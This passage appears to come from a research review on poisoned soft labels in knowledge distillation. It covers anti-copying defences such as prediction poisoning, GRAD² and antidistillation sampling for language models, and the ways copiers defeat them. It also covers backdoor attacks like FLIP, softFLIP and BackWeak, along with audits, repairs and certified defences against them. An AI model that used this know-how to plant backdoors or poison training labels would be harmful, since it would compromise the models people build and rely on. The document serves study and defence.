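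The formula is also hard to undo, because it lowers large probabilities and raises very small ones. Before rescaling, probabilities of 0.27 and 0.0005 both become about 0.32, so the copier can't tell which was the original value.

On CIFAR-10, a copy trained on 19,200 unaltered answers chose the same class as the original model for 82% of test images. When the answers were altered with reverse sigmoid, agreement fell to 40%. The owner's accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%, but the alteration changed the top class on 15% of images. Reverse sigmoid also makes the probabilities nearly useless to honest customers. When Orekondy and colleagues applied it to MNIST, with an average distance of 1 between the original and altered vectors, the altered vectors had an entropy of 3.02 bits, close to the 3.32 bits of a uniform vector over ten classes.

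### Turning the copier's gradient

Orekondy and colleagues aimed at the copier's training directly. Let G be a matrix with one row per class, where row j is the direction in weight space that makes the copy more confident in class j. Training on a soft label p then moves the copy along Gᵀp, a weighted sum of these rows. The owner looks for the altered label p′ that turns this step as far as possible from its true direction:

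maximise ‖ Gᵀp′ / ‖Gᵀp′‖ − Gᵀp / ‖Gᵀp‖ ‖²

where p′ is a valid soft label and Σⱼ |p′ⱼ − pⱼ| ≤ ε

Dividing by the lengths leaves only the directions, so the expression equals 2(1 − cos a), where a is the angle between the two steps. The limit ε protects honest users. A variant also requires the top class to stay the same.

The owner doesn't have the copier's network, so they compute G from a stand-in. An untrained network with random weights worked best. Orekondy and colleagues conjecture that a stand-in with a high loss gives more useful gradients. Their method finds an approximate solution. It tries each one-hot vector, picks the one that turns the gradient most, and mixes as much of it into the honest label as the limit allows. If that vector is "truck" and ε is 0.2, the husky's label becomes about (0.65, 0.24, 0.11).

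On MNIST, prediction poisoning reduced the accuracy of a copy made with 50,000 queries from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the accuracy of the owner's model fell by less than one point. On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and that of the owner's model fell by two points.

The gradients turned less than these results might suggest. On CIFAR-10, with a limit just below 1, they turned by an average of 24.9°, even when the owner knew the copy's exact weights. A step of normal length that is 25° off still makes about 90% of its normal progress. The average angle passed 90° and the copy got worse as it trained only at a limit of 2, which lets the owner replace the whole vector.

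### Steering it somewhere

Mazeika and colleagues replaced "away from the true direction" with a direction z that the owner chooses. The problem then becomes

maximise Σⱼ p′ⱼ vⱼ, where v = Gz

under the same constraints. The number vⱼ measures how far training on class j pushes the copy along z. Because the objective is linear in the label, this is a linear programme, and the best solution is easy to find. The owner takes ε/2 of the probability from the classes with the lowest values and gives it to the class with the highest. If ε is 0.2, dog has the lowest value and truck the highest, the husky's label becomes (0.62, 0.27, 0.11), the same soft edit as in the earlier example. Finding v costs about as much as three extra runs of the stand-in network, whereas prediction poisoning needs a separate gradient for every class.

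The choice of z matters because edits to different images can cancel out. Mazeika and colleagues got better results by pushing every weight of the copy in the same arbitrary direction on every image than by opposing each image's gradient. Their full defence, GRAD², also trains the stand-in on the copier's queries.

The table shows the copy's error rate, in percent, when the copier sends pictures similar to the owner's. Without a defence, the error is 9.0% on CIFAR-10 and 40.3% on the bird pictures. The random method moves probability to a randomly chosen wrong class.

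| Method | CIFAR-10, distance 0.1 | CIFAR-10, distance 0.5 | Birds, distance 0.1 | Birds, distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.0 | 9.3 | 41.3 | 50.7 |
| Prediction poisoning | 8.7 | 9.5 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| GRAD² | 9.5 | 15.5 | 41.8 | 55.6 |

None of the methods does much at a distance of 0.1, which moves 0.05 of the probability in each answer. At 0.5, GRAD² is clearly the best on CIFAR-10. On the bird images, random edits alone cause about two thirds of the damage, so the optimisation adds less. If the limit is instead a one-point loss in the owner's CIFAR-10 accuracy, GRAD² raises the copy's error to 16.4% and prediction poisoning raises it to 12.6%.

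Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that GRAD² assumes the copier sends a large batch of queries at once, which the owner can train on before answering. They also consider both gradient methods too slow for systems such as self-driving cars. Their alternative applies reverse sigmoid only when the top probability is above a threshold, and it answers 37 times faster.

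Mazeika and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to an ordinary poisoning attack. They chose a test image and a class, and set z to push the copy towards giving that class to that image. The copier sent only unrelated pictures as queries, yet the finished copy gave the chosen class an abnormally high probability on that image. An owner could use this as a hidden watermark to prove theft, but a malicious supplier could use it to cause a targeted error. The experiment assumed ideal conditions, with full access to the copy's weights and a new z after every training step. It therefore shows that bounded edits to soft labels can plant a specific behaviour, but not that someone could do so without access to the copy.

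### A teacher trained to mislead

The methods so far edit a model's answers. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, instead trained a "nasty teacher", whose unedited outputs mislead students. Its loss for one example is

H(true label, teacher) − w · T² · KL(teacher at T, normal model at T)

The first term keeps the teacher accurate. The second rewards it for giving probabilities that differ from those of a fixed, ordinarily trained network. The weight w is small, between 0.004 and 0.01. The resulting teacher usually picks the right class but also gives high probabilities to unrelated ones, such as "dog" for a bird. The training objective protects only accuracy for honest users, so the other probabilities don't have to be meaningful.

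The table gives student accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 teachers. The nasty versions of these teachers were at most one percentage point less accurate than the normal ones, although another nasty teacher lost 2.6 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Dataset and student | No teacher | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 86.64 | 87.75 | 82.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.13 | 95.39 | 93.41 |
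| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNet-V2 | 71.17 | 74.24 | 64.49 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet-V2 | 69.12 | 73.11 | 3.45 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 58.73 | 61.45 | 44.73 |

Because the damage is in the model's weights, an owner who publishes the weights could use this method as easily as one who offers the model as a service. But every student in the table would have done better if trained on true labels without the teacher. A copier who has true labels and compares the results of both kinds of training will notice this, so the method is more of a threat to copiers who have no labels of their own.

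Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) soon contradicted the claim in the title. *Distilling the Undistillable* presents two ways to get past the defence and reports that they increase what a student learns from a nasty teacher by up to 68.63%. It also draws on these findings to propose an improved version of the defence.

### Language models

A company that sells access to a language model usually returns text, so anyone copying the model trains on hard labels. The owner can still alter the soft labels from which the model draws each token. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani and colleagues, 2025) does this by favouring tokens that are likely under the original model and harmful to a student trained on them.

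To estimate the harm, the owner uses a stand-in student and a task the copier is likely to care about, such as maths. The owner shifts the stand-in's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task and checks which tokens become more probable. Training on those tokens would push a student's weights in the same direction. These changes in probability are the values v from gradient redirection, with tokens as the classes and "worse at maths" as the direction z. A parameter λ sets how strongly they affect sampling, and at λ = 0 the model samples normally.

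Honest users lose much more accuracy than in the image experiments. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), the method reduces a student's accuracy by about 40% when the teacher's accuracy falls by 20%. This trade-off is still far better than the one from raising the sampling temperature, but few customers would accept a model that gets a fifth fewer maths problems right.

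A copier can also keep training after distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with a small Qwen model that learns from poisoned solutions and then trains with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It concludes that this further training easily breaks the defense. This makes sense because the reward, much like true labels in ordinary distillation, comes from a source the owner doesn't control.

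*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested simpler defences that edit the finished text. Jiang writes that providers forbid distillation in their terms of service and have explored paraphrasing, shortening and deliberately corrupting answers, but have not tested these methods systematically. The experiments used 10,000 prompts, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. The table shows each defence at its strongest setting, and the last column gives the average relative loss in the teacher's own scores.

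| Defence | Student, maths (%) | Student, code (%) | Student, conversation (of 10) | Cost to honest users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
| Free paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8 |
| Answers cut to 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1 |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that seriously damaged the copiers' models, and it did so only in maths. It also cut the teacher's maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%, so it hurt customers more than copiers. Most of the other differences are probably noise, because with 500 maths problems and 164 coding problems, each score has a standard error of about two points.

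Jiang concludes that defences of this kind are inadequate, but none of the ten experiments measures the student's performance before distillation. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was already a capable model. If it scored almost as well before training, distillation added little ability for a defence to remove. Jiang notes that the student trained without reasoning ended up worse than it started. The study also leaves out defences that change how the teacher samples, so it isn't evidence against antidistillation sampling.

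### How copiers respond

A copier's simplest response is to keep only the top class of each answer (the hard label) and discard the probabilities. Lee, Edwards and colleagues found that, against reverse sigmoid, this raised a CIFAR-10 copy's agreement with the original model from 40% to 78%, close to the 82% reached without a defence. They don't count this as a failure of the defence, because the copier needed four times as many queries as it would have needed to get the same result from an undefended service, and about 64 times as many on MNIST. *Isolation and Induction* (2023), however, says that the method fails against copiers who use hard labels.

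Orekondy and colleagues got the same result with the variant of prediction poisoning that preserves the top class. Copiers who used only that class recovered up to the full accuracy of a copy made from an undefended model. The loss from ignoring the probabilities depends on the task. With 50,000 queries to an undefended service, copiers lost 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 but 23.4 points on the bird dataset, where 200 classes make the probabilities much more informative.

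The full version of prediction poisoning sometimes changes the top class, so it still lowered the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy by nine points when the copier used only that class. GRAD² also remained effective in most of Mazeika and colleagues' tests. Copiers who used only the top class started with a higher error, but their error rose less as the edits grew, so using only the top class helps mainly against strong defences.

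Better training makes even the wrong top classes less harmful. In *Black-Box Dissector* (Wang and colleagues, 2021), copiers see only hard labels. They cover the part of an image that the copy relies on most and ask the service about the image again. They also have the copy make its own soft labels by averaging its predictions over several partly covered versions of each image, a form of self-distillation. The paper reports these CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, against prediction poisoning.

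| Model | No defence | Distance limit 0.5 | Distance limit 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy | 74.44 | 71.83 | 58.01 |
| New method without self-distillation | 79.02 | 78.87 | 76.49 |
| New method | 80.47 | 80.01 | 79.23 |
| Owner's model | 91.56 | 91.56 | 89.45 |

At the higher limit, the ordinary copy lost 16 points and the improved one just over 1. The 16-point loss is surprisingly large, given that the owner's model lost only 2.1. A limit of 0.8 lets the owner put about 0.4 on a wrong class, which makes that class the top one whenever the unpoisoned top probability is below about 0.67. The owner's model is probably seldom that unsure about CIFAR-10 pictures but often unsure about the miscellaneous ImageNet pictures the copier sends. If so, the copier would receive most of the false labels.

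**Repeated queries** give a copier only limited help. Orekondy and colleagues let the copier send each image several times, with or without small crops and flips, and the defence still worked. Averaging removes random noise, but prediction poisoning gives the same altered answer every time because its stand-in is fixed. Antidistillation sampling varies its answers, but more samples would only help the copier estimate the altered distribution more precisely. Averaging should be more useful against Jiang's wrong answers, if the service decides afresh each time whether to corrupt a reply. At a 30% rate, a majority of three replies would be wrong at most 22% of the time.

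**Recovering the original probabilities** has worked worst of all. Lee, Edwards and colleagues trained a small network to reverse the change, using 16,670 pairs of original and altered vectors, far more help than a real copier would have. The network recovered some of the lost information, but the resulting copy agreed with the original model on only 22% of images, compared with 40% for a copier who didn't try to reverse the change. Building the reverse sigmoid into the copy gave 10%, the same as guessing. These are early attempts by the people who designed the defence, so they don't rule out a better attempt. With ten classes and at most two possible original values for each entry, a computer would have no more than 1,024 combinations to check per vector, which is a small number.

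Someone who trains a student model and expects altered labels therefore does best to rely on the information the poisoner needs to keep accurate. For a service with paying customers, that is mainly the top class. A malicious supplier has less reason to keep the top class correct, and FLIP works entirely by making it wrong.

Because the owner is trying to make the copy inaccurate, a copier with a few hundred labelled test images can try several defences against the poisoning and keep whichever gives the most accurate copy. The victim of a backdoor can't use the same test to find which defence removed it, because a backdoor barely changes accuracy on clean images.

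## Which checks and repairs work against poisoned soft labels?

Researchers have tested several defences on FLIP's hard flips, and some remove the backdoor almost entirely. There is much less evidence about soft edits, and an audit designed to find wrong class names may miss them. A user's safest response is probably to rely less on the supplied probabilities, either by keeping only the top class of each vector or by mixing in true labels. Repairing a compromised teacher can also stop its backdoor from reaching the student, but in the one test on BackWeak the repair reduced accuracy a lot.

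### Searching a model trained on the suspect labels

Jha and colleagues tested three defences that follow the same plan. The user trains a model on the suspect labels and records its last hidden layer's features for each training image. The user then looks for images whose features are unusual for their class, deletes them and trains again.

The methods differ in how they identify images that don't fit their class. Clustering splits each class into two groups and treats one as suspicious. PCA finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and removes the images furthest out along it. SPECTRE first estimates how a class normally varies, using statistics that a minority of outliers can't distort much, and then looks for images that deviate from that estimate.

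An invented example shows why SPECTRE can succeed where PCA fails. Suppose that pictures of deer vary by 10 units in brightness but by only 1 unit in a second feature, and that the relabelled trucks differ from deer by 4 units in the second feature. PCA picks out brightness because it varies most, and so misses the trucks. SPECTRE compares each difference with the normal variation in that feature, so it detects the trucks, which differ by four times the normal amount.

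The table shows attack success in percent on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger and number of flips | No defence | Clustering | PCA | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, 300 | 54.9 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 0.2 |
| Wave, 1,500 | 99.8 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 1.7 |
| Corner patches, 300 | 95.3 | 86.5 | 95.2 | 0.1 |
| Corner patches, 1,500 | 99.9 | 96.4 | 98.3 | 3.4 |
| Three pixels, 1,500 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Clustering and PCA largely fail on the two stronger triggers. Their results for 1,500 flips with the wave trigger have standard errors of 7 to 8 points, so they may have worked in a few of the ten runs and failed in the rest. SPECTRE works in every row. With 1,500 flips and the wave trigger, it also raises clean accuracy from 89.9% to 91.5%, recovering more than half of the accuracy lost to the flips.

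Two of the FLIP researchers also helped create SPECTRE, so an independent test is valuable. Dey and Islam ran their own version of SPECTRE on the same 1,500 flips and measured 0.97% attack success. But they note that SPECTRE normally uses the number of poisoned examples to decide how many to delete, and a real user doesn't know that number. They had it delete 20% of every class, or 10,000 images, about 8,600 of which had correct labels.

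### Features that never depended on the labels

All three defences search the features of a model that has learned the poisoned labels. These features are poorly suited to detection because training pulls the relabelled images towards their falsely assigned class. Dey and Islam measured this effect by keeping the test fixed and changing only the features.

Their simplest test finds the 20 training images most similar to a given image and counts how many have a different label. A dog labelled "cat" should look suspicious if its neighbours are labelled "dog". They scored the test by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with a flipped label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen image with a correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

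For dogs relabelled as cats, the neighbour test scored 0.546 on the poisoned model's features, hardly better than guessing. It scored 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without any of the dataset's labels. As a control, the test was also run on features from the first network after retraining on correct labels, and it scored 0.995. The poisoned model's features were therefore useless for this test because the model had learned the false labels, not because of the network's design.

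Label-free features help only tests that compare an image with its own label. Clustering ignores the labels within a class and looks for a separate group, which the poisoned model helps create. When Dey and Islam switched clustering to DINOv2 features, its AUROC within the "cat" class fell from 0.903 to 0.122.

Their best audit averages the features of all images with a given label, which gives one centre per class. An image's score is

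score = (similarity to the closest other centre) − (similarity to its own label's centre)

A high score means that the image fits another class better. Flipped images distort the centres, so the audit drops the 20% of images in each class that are furthest from the centre, then recomputes it. The table shows the results of deleting the suspicious images and retraining, averaged over three training runs. Every attack in the table used the wave trigger and 1,500 flips.

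| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.47 | 99.73 |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94 | 0.97 |
| Truck to deer, class centres | 2,981 | 92.23 | 0.20 |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.33 | 94.67 |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12 | 51.30 |
| Dog to cat, class centres | 2,728 | 91.88 | 24.30 |

The class-centre audit removes the truck backdoor and brings clean accuracy within half a point of the 92.57% reached by a model trained on correct labels. It only partly removes the dog backdoor, which still raises the share of triggered dogs classified as cats about 18 points above a clean model's 6.1%.

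The likely reason is that some dogs look very similar to cats. Dey and Islam counted the images that could change class and still match at least half of their neighbours' labels. They found 265 dogs that could change to "cat" in this way, but no trucks that could change to "deer". For two other attacks, the counts were 72 and 82, and about a quarter of each attack survived the audit too. The count is zero for 29 of CIFAR-10's 90 ordered pairs of classes, but they tested only one of those pairs, so it is uncertain how often the audit removes a backdoor completely. An attacker who knows which audit a user will run can also weaken it.

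The audit takes little compute. Computing the DINOv2 features takes about 8% of the time needed to train the classifier, whereas SPECTRE requires a complete extra training run. However, DINOv2 was trained on web images that resemble those in CIFAR-10, so it may group medical scans or satellite pictures much less well. Dey and Islam didn't test it on either.

### Why a better detection score can leave a worse model

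Choosing the audit with the highest AUROC can be a mistake. Dey and Islam compared the class-centre audit with Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, and used each to delete 2,728 images from the dog-to-cat dataset. Confident Learning had the higher AUROC, 0.959 against 0.951, but the model trained on the images left after its deletions had 67.3% attack success, against 25.7% for the class-centre audit.

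AUROC averages over the whole ranking, whereas a user deletes only the images at the top. The dataset has 48,500 correctly labelled images. An AUROC of 0.951 means that an average of about 2,400 of them rank above a flipped image, and 0.959 means about 2,000. These averages are a poor guide to how many flips are among the first 2,728 images. If an audit ranks most flips near the top but a few extremely far down, those few can give it a lower AUROC than an audit that catches fewer flips among the images the user deletes. AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking, and the class-centre audit scores higher on it, by 0.727 to 0.353.

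Even a higher AUPRC doesn't guarantee a better model. A variant of the neighbour test scored higher than the original on both measures but left attack success slightly higher for trucks and dogs, possibly because some flips contribute more to the backdoor than others, so it matters which ones an audit misses.

An audit that finds two thirds of the flipped labels can leave most of the danger in place. In the dog attack, the neighbour test caught 67.7% of the 1,500 flips, which left about 485, and attack success was still 53.6%. In the truck attack, it caught 91.3%, which left about 130, and attack success fell to 8.6%. Dey and Islam recommend judging an audit by retraining the model. That works well for researchers, who know the trigger, but a user who doesn't know it can measure only clean accuracy.

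### What carries over to soft labels

Neither team tested its defences on soft labels, and there don't seem to be direct tests elsewhere. We can still work out where the audits would have problems.

The neighbour test needs a new definition of disagreement for soft labels. One natural choice is how much probability would have to move to turn an image's label into the average of its neighbours' labels. Among correctly labelled trucks, a truck flipped to deer scores 1, while a truck with 0.2 probability on deer scores 0.2, well below the threshold of 0.5 that Dey and Islam used for flips.

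Lowering the threshold would also flag unpoisoned labels. Suppose the dogs most similar to the husky average 0.05 on wolf, while the husky has 0.27. The husky's score is then at least 0.22, higher than the edited truck's, although its label is reasonable. The test also fails if the attacker edits the neighbours in the same way, because an image with 0.2 on deer matches neighbours that have the same value.

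The class-centre audit has a similar weakness if the user assigns each image to its top class. An edited truck whose top class is still "truck" gets the same score as an unedited one. SPECTRE would examine it alongside all the other trucks. FLIP's relabelled trucks form an unusual minority among the deer, but small edits leave every truck in its own class, so SPECTRE may have no separate group to find.

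A more basic problem with deletion is that it relies on most of the labels being good. If an attacker has altered all 50,000 vectors to a similar degree, deleting 3,000 of them leaves 94% of the edits in place. Deletion could still help if a small part of the dataset causes most of the attack's effect. On ResNet-32, the rounded softFLIP labels performed like ordinary FLIP with at most about 1,500 flips, which suggests that a small number of altered images can be enough. On ResNet-18, rounding weakened the attack considerably, so the edits that rounding removes probably matter more there.

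A user who can't identify the bad vectors can keep the images and replace the labels. Dey and Islam tested only deletion. They see the obvious next steps as relabelling, giving suspicious examples less weight and using a more tolerant loss.

### Keeping only the top class

The simplest replacement for each supplied soft label is a hard label for its top class. The user needs no trusted data and doesn't have to know who the attacker is or what the trigger looks like.

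If every top class is correct, hardening removes the attack, because the result is the same as a dataset with clean hard labels. This would hold for softFLIP at any true-label weight above 0.5 if it mixes probabilities. If it mixes logits, some wrong classes stay on top, and hardening turns those soft labels into flipped hard labels. In that case, the results for rounded labels suggest that hardening would weaken the attack on ResNet-18 but not on ResNet-32.

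Hardening is therefore only a partial defence, but it forces a supplier to use flips, for which there are tested audits. A user could harden the labels and then apply the class-centre audit. If these labels are at least as easy to audit as the FLIP labels Dey and Islam examined, the results should resemble theirs, where the audit left no backdoor for some pairs of classes and about a quarter of the attack for others. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

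How well hardening works against a compromised teacher depends on the kind of backdoor. BackWeak seems to work through small shifts in the teacher's probabilities, since its success fell to 21.1% when the student trained at a temperature of 1. Hardening removes every shift that doesn't change the top class, so it should weaken BackWeak further. It should do little against the natural triggers of INK and DAR, because those teachers rank the attacker's class first on clean images that contain the trigger pattern. Hidden traits in language models can also pass through hard labels.

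Hardening the labels, which keeps only the top class, reduces accuracy more on some tasks than others. Copiers who used only the top class lost 0.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 23.4 on the bird photographs. A user might recover some of this accuracy by training one model on the hardened labels and then training a second on the first model's soft outputs. This still excludes the supplier's small probabilities, but not any wrong top classes.

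### Adding true labels

A user who has true labels can include them in the distillation loss, as the standard recipe already does. At a temperature of 1, the two loss terms merge into a single label, which shows exactly how much this dilutes an edit. Let e be the true hard label, s the attacker's optimised soft label, α the true-label weight in softFLIP and w the weight on the supplied vector. If softFLIP mixes probabilities, the merged label is

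w · [α · e + (1 − α) · s] + (1 − w) · e = [1 − w(1 − α)] · e + w(1 − α) · s

The true-label weight therefore rises from α to 1 − w(1 − α). For w = 0.5 and α = 0.8, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9.

Jha and colleagues measured softFLIP at both weights, so we can use their results to predict how this defence would perform, though they didn't test the defence itself. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then attack success, in percent.

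| Network and trigger | Supplied vectors only (measured at 0.8) | With true labels added (predicted from 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, wave | 91.02 / 99.0 | 91.95 / 25.3 |
| ResNet-32, corner patches | 89.86 / 100 | 90.85 / 100 |
| ResNet-32, three pixels | 91.64 / 5.1 | 92.04 / 0.1 |
| ResNet-18, wave | 93.67 / 86.1 | 93.91 / 33.6 |

Adding true labels should sharply weaken the wave attack and improve clean accuracy. It should have no effect on the corner patches, where softFLIP still succeeds every time at a weight of 0.9. If softFLIP mixes logits, the supplied vectors don't have the form above and the prediction doesn't hold.

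The formula also limits how much any supplier can corrupt a label at a temperature of 1. Even if the supplied vectors give the true label no weight (α = 0), the merged label still gives it a weight of 1 − w. A user who sets w to 0.1 therefore never trains on a label with more than 0.1 of its probability on the wrong classes. The corner patches suggest that even this may be too much, and the next section considers whether such a limit can become a guarantee.

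At higher temperatures the two terms no longer merge, because one compares the target with the student's softened prediction and the other uses the student's ordinary prediction. When Wang and Zhao tested BackWeak at a temperature of 5, lowering the teacher's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced attack success from 97.4% to 86.1%. A weight of 0.1 left attack success at 18.5%, well above the 3.7% in students of a clean teacher.

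A user who has true labels for every image can also check the supplied vectors directly and discard any with the wrong top class. This removes all outright flips, and the user can then use the loss weight to dilute the small edits that remain. Neither step helps on images without true labels, and many users want a teacher because they have few or none.

### Comparing independent teachers

When true labels are missing, a second teacher can be used to dilute the attack instead. If the user averages the probabilities of m teachers and only one is compromised, the attacker's changes shrink to 1/m of their size. At a temperature of 1, averaging two teachers therefore dilutes an attack as much as a weight of 0.5 on true labels does, but the average also includes the uncompromised teacher's mistakes.

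The user can also compare the teachers' answers. When only two teachers are available and they disagree, the user can't tell which one is at fault, but with three or more, the user can apply the robust rules from federated distillation, such as the geometric median, which limit the influence of a single outlier. For the DAR teachers, counting how often each teacher predicts each class may be enough, because a poisoned teacher probably predicts the attacker's class far more often than a clean model does. The BackWeak teacher fine-tuned at one hundredth of the original step size lost about 3.5 points of accuracy, and the user could use a second teacher of the same design as a baseline for accuracy.

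This protection depends on the teachers being independent. Two models that different people fine-tuned from the same public weights may both inherit a backdoor from those weights, and then they will agree with each other. The user would therefore want teachers with different training data and starting weights, as well as different publishers.

Agreement between teachers is also weak evidence when the transfer set may contain poisoned images. Ma and colleagues used images that a clean teacher misclassified, and they conclude that a user has to know where the distillation data came from even if the teacher is trustworthy. They didn't test a second clean teacher. A second teacher might classify these images correctly, and the disagreement would then expose them. But perturbations designed to fool one network often fool others, so both teachers could make the same mistake.

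A user who fully trusts one of the teachers can simply distil from that teacher alone. Comparing teachers makes sense mainly when the user doubts all of them, or when the suspect teacher is much more accurate than the trusted one.

### Distilling without real data

In data-free distillation, the user has a teacher but no images to train the student on. A generator creates artificial inputs instead, often guided by the teacher's responses. This removes the risk of a poisoned dataset but lets the teacher influence the inputs as well as the labels. If the generator searches for inputs that the teacher classifies with high confidence, it might recreate something like the trigger, since the trigger reliably makes a backdoored teacher confident.

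*Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023) addresses this setting with anti-backdoor data-free distillation, which aims to keep a poisoned teacher's backdoor out of the student. This is harder than in ordinary distillation because the user has no clean images for repairing the teacher and no true labels to dilute its outputs. The user also can't measure the student's clean accuracy without real test images.

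Training students on computer-generated images instead of real ones does not by itself stop backdoors, since the DAR backdoors also reached students trained that way. A defence that only checks inputs for artificial triggers could miss these backdoors, because their triggers also occur in ordinary images.

### Repairing the teacher or the student

A user who suspects a backdoor can also try to remove it from the model's weights. Wang and Zhao tested neural attention distillation on their BackWeak teachers. The user first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect teacher on a small clean dataset. The user then trains the suspect teacher until its attention maps, which show where in an image its internal layers respond most strongly, match those of the copy. Finally, the user distils a student from the repaired teacher.

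The table shows results on CIFAR-10, in percent, before and after the repair. The last column gives the attack success rate for students of a clean teacher.

| Teacher design | Teacher's clean accuracy | Student's clean accuracy | Student's attack success | Clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 87.97 → 70.67 | 89.79 → 85.73 | 97.51 → 3.34 | 3.73 |
| VGG-16 | 86.14 → 77.12 | 88.90 → 86.28 | 99.30 → 3.23 | 3.44 |
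| RegNet-Y | 87.31 → 63.01 | 89.28 → 83.86 | 96.63 → 9.80 | 11.92 |

The repair lowers attack success to the level of a student that never had a backdoor. Wang and Zhao attribute this to how the BackWeak attack reaches the student, through small shifts that are easy to erase when the teacher's internal features change.

However, the repair may leave the teachers too inaccurate to be worth using. All three repaired teachers are less accurate than the students they train. With a ResNet-34 teacher, a student trained with a weight of only 0.1 on the unrepaired teacher reached 90.1% clean accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the student of the repaired teacher. A user with true labels for all the images might therefore do better training without a teacher. The comparison is less clear for someone who has only a small clean dataset. More careful tuning might also make the repair less damaging.

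Checking inputs after deployment worked less well. SCALE-UP brightens an image in steps and flags it if the model's confidence stays unusually stable, as it does with many conventional backdoors. With BackWeak, confidence fell similarly for clean and triggered images, so SCALE-UP couldn't tell them apart.

Repair also can't be expected to stop triggers that work on any model. Wang and Zhao argue that ADBA and SCAR may resist repair for this reason. Cleaning the weights makes a backdoored model more like a normal one, but on CIFAR-10 a normal model already responds to the ADBA trigger.

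Some repair methods make use of soft labels. Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, observe that a backdoored model usually ranks an image's true class second when the trigger is present. In one test, the true class was among the top two answers for more than 80% of triggered images. They therefore train a second model on the first one's probabilities but leave out the class named by the training label. For a triggered image of a dog labelled "truck", removing "truck" leaves "dog" as the most likely class. The two models then learn from each other on a clean dataset about 1% as large as the training set. Huo and Wolter report that the method works against six attacks on image classifiers.

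All six attacks put triggers in the training images, and the method could backfire against soft edits. The softFLIP truck has a label of 0.801 truck, 0.198 deer and 0.001 horse. If the first model learns to reproduce that label, leaving out "truck" and rescaling the rest gives 0.995 deer and 0.005 horse. The step that removes a false hard label would then make the soft edit dominate the second model's training. The clean data might correct this later, but a repair for false hard labels may not work on soft ones.

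*Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) describes a repair that takes place during distillation. The method removes suspected poison from the features in a chosen number of the teacher's layers so the student can learn from the cleaned features.

*BeDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combines repair of text classifiers with a search for poisoned examples. It copies the suspect model and fine-tunes the copy on a few clean texts with deliberately wrong labels. This disrupts the copy's normal behaviour but is designed to leave the backdoor intact, so training texts on which the copy and the original still agree are probably poisoned. The method then trains a repaired model to imitate the original on clean texts and to differ from it on the poisoned ones.

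On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, this reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 95.95% to 1.79%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left it at 66.53%, so a small amount of extra training isn't always enough to remove a backdoor. But Wu and colleagues' method depends on finding training examples that contain the trigger, and a student that acquired its backdoor from soft labels on clean inputs has no such examples in its training data.

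## Can a student be guaranteed safe from altered soft labels?

An audit or repair that stops one attack may fail against the next. A certificate is stronger because it proves that no attack within a stated budget can change a model's prediction for one particular input. Some certificates cover hundreds of label flips, but when all the soft labels have changed a little, the guarantees are good only for linear and kernel models and weaken quickly for neural networks.

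The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate for a given budget. A certificate means unaltered labels would have produced the same prediction, not that the prediction is right. The certificate can apply to a triggered image as well as a clean one, so the user doesn't have to know the trigger, but a trigger that fools every model will still work.

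### Voting among separate models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. Each label belongs to only one part, so altering it can change at most one vote. In the version for label attacks, all the models share image features that a network has learned without labels. This version suits attacks by a labelling supplier, who can't alter the images.

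Suppose 25 models vote on a picture, with 15 votes for truck, 9 for deer and 1 for frog, and deer wins ties because it comes first in the list of classes. An attacker who turns two truck votes into deer votes makes the result 13 to 11, and truck still wins. A third changed vote makes it 12 to 12, and deer wins. The prediction is therefore safe against two altered labels. In general, the number is

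⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the rival − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 if it doesn't, and the rival is whichever class gives the smallest result. The user can do this count on the suspect dataset itself. If the attacker altered at most two labels, restoring them would change at most two votes, so the clean labels would also have given "truck".

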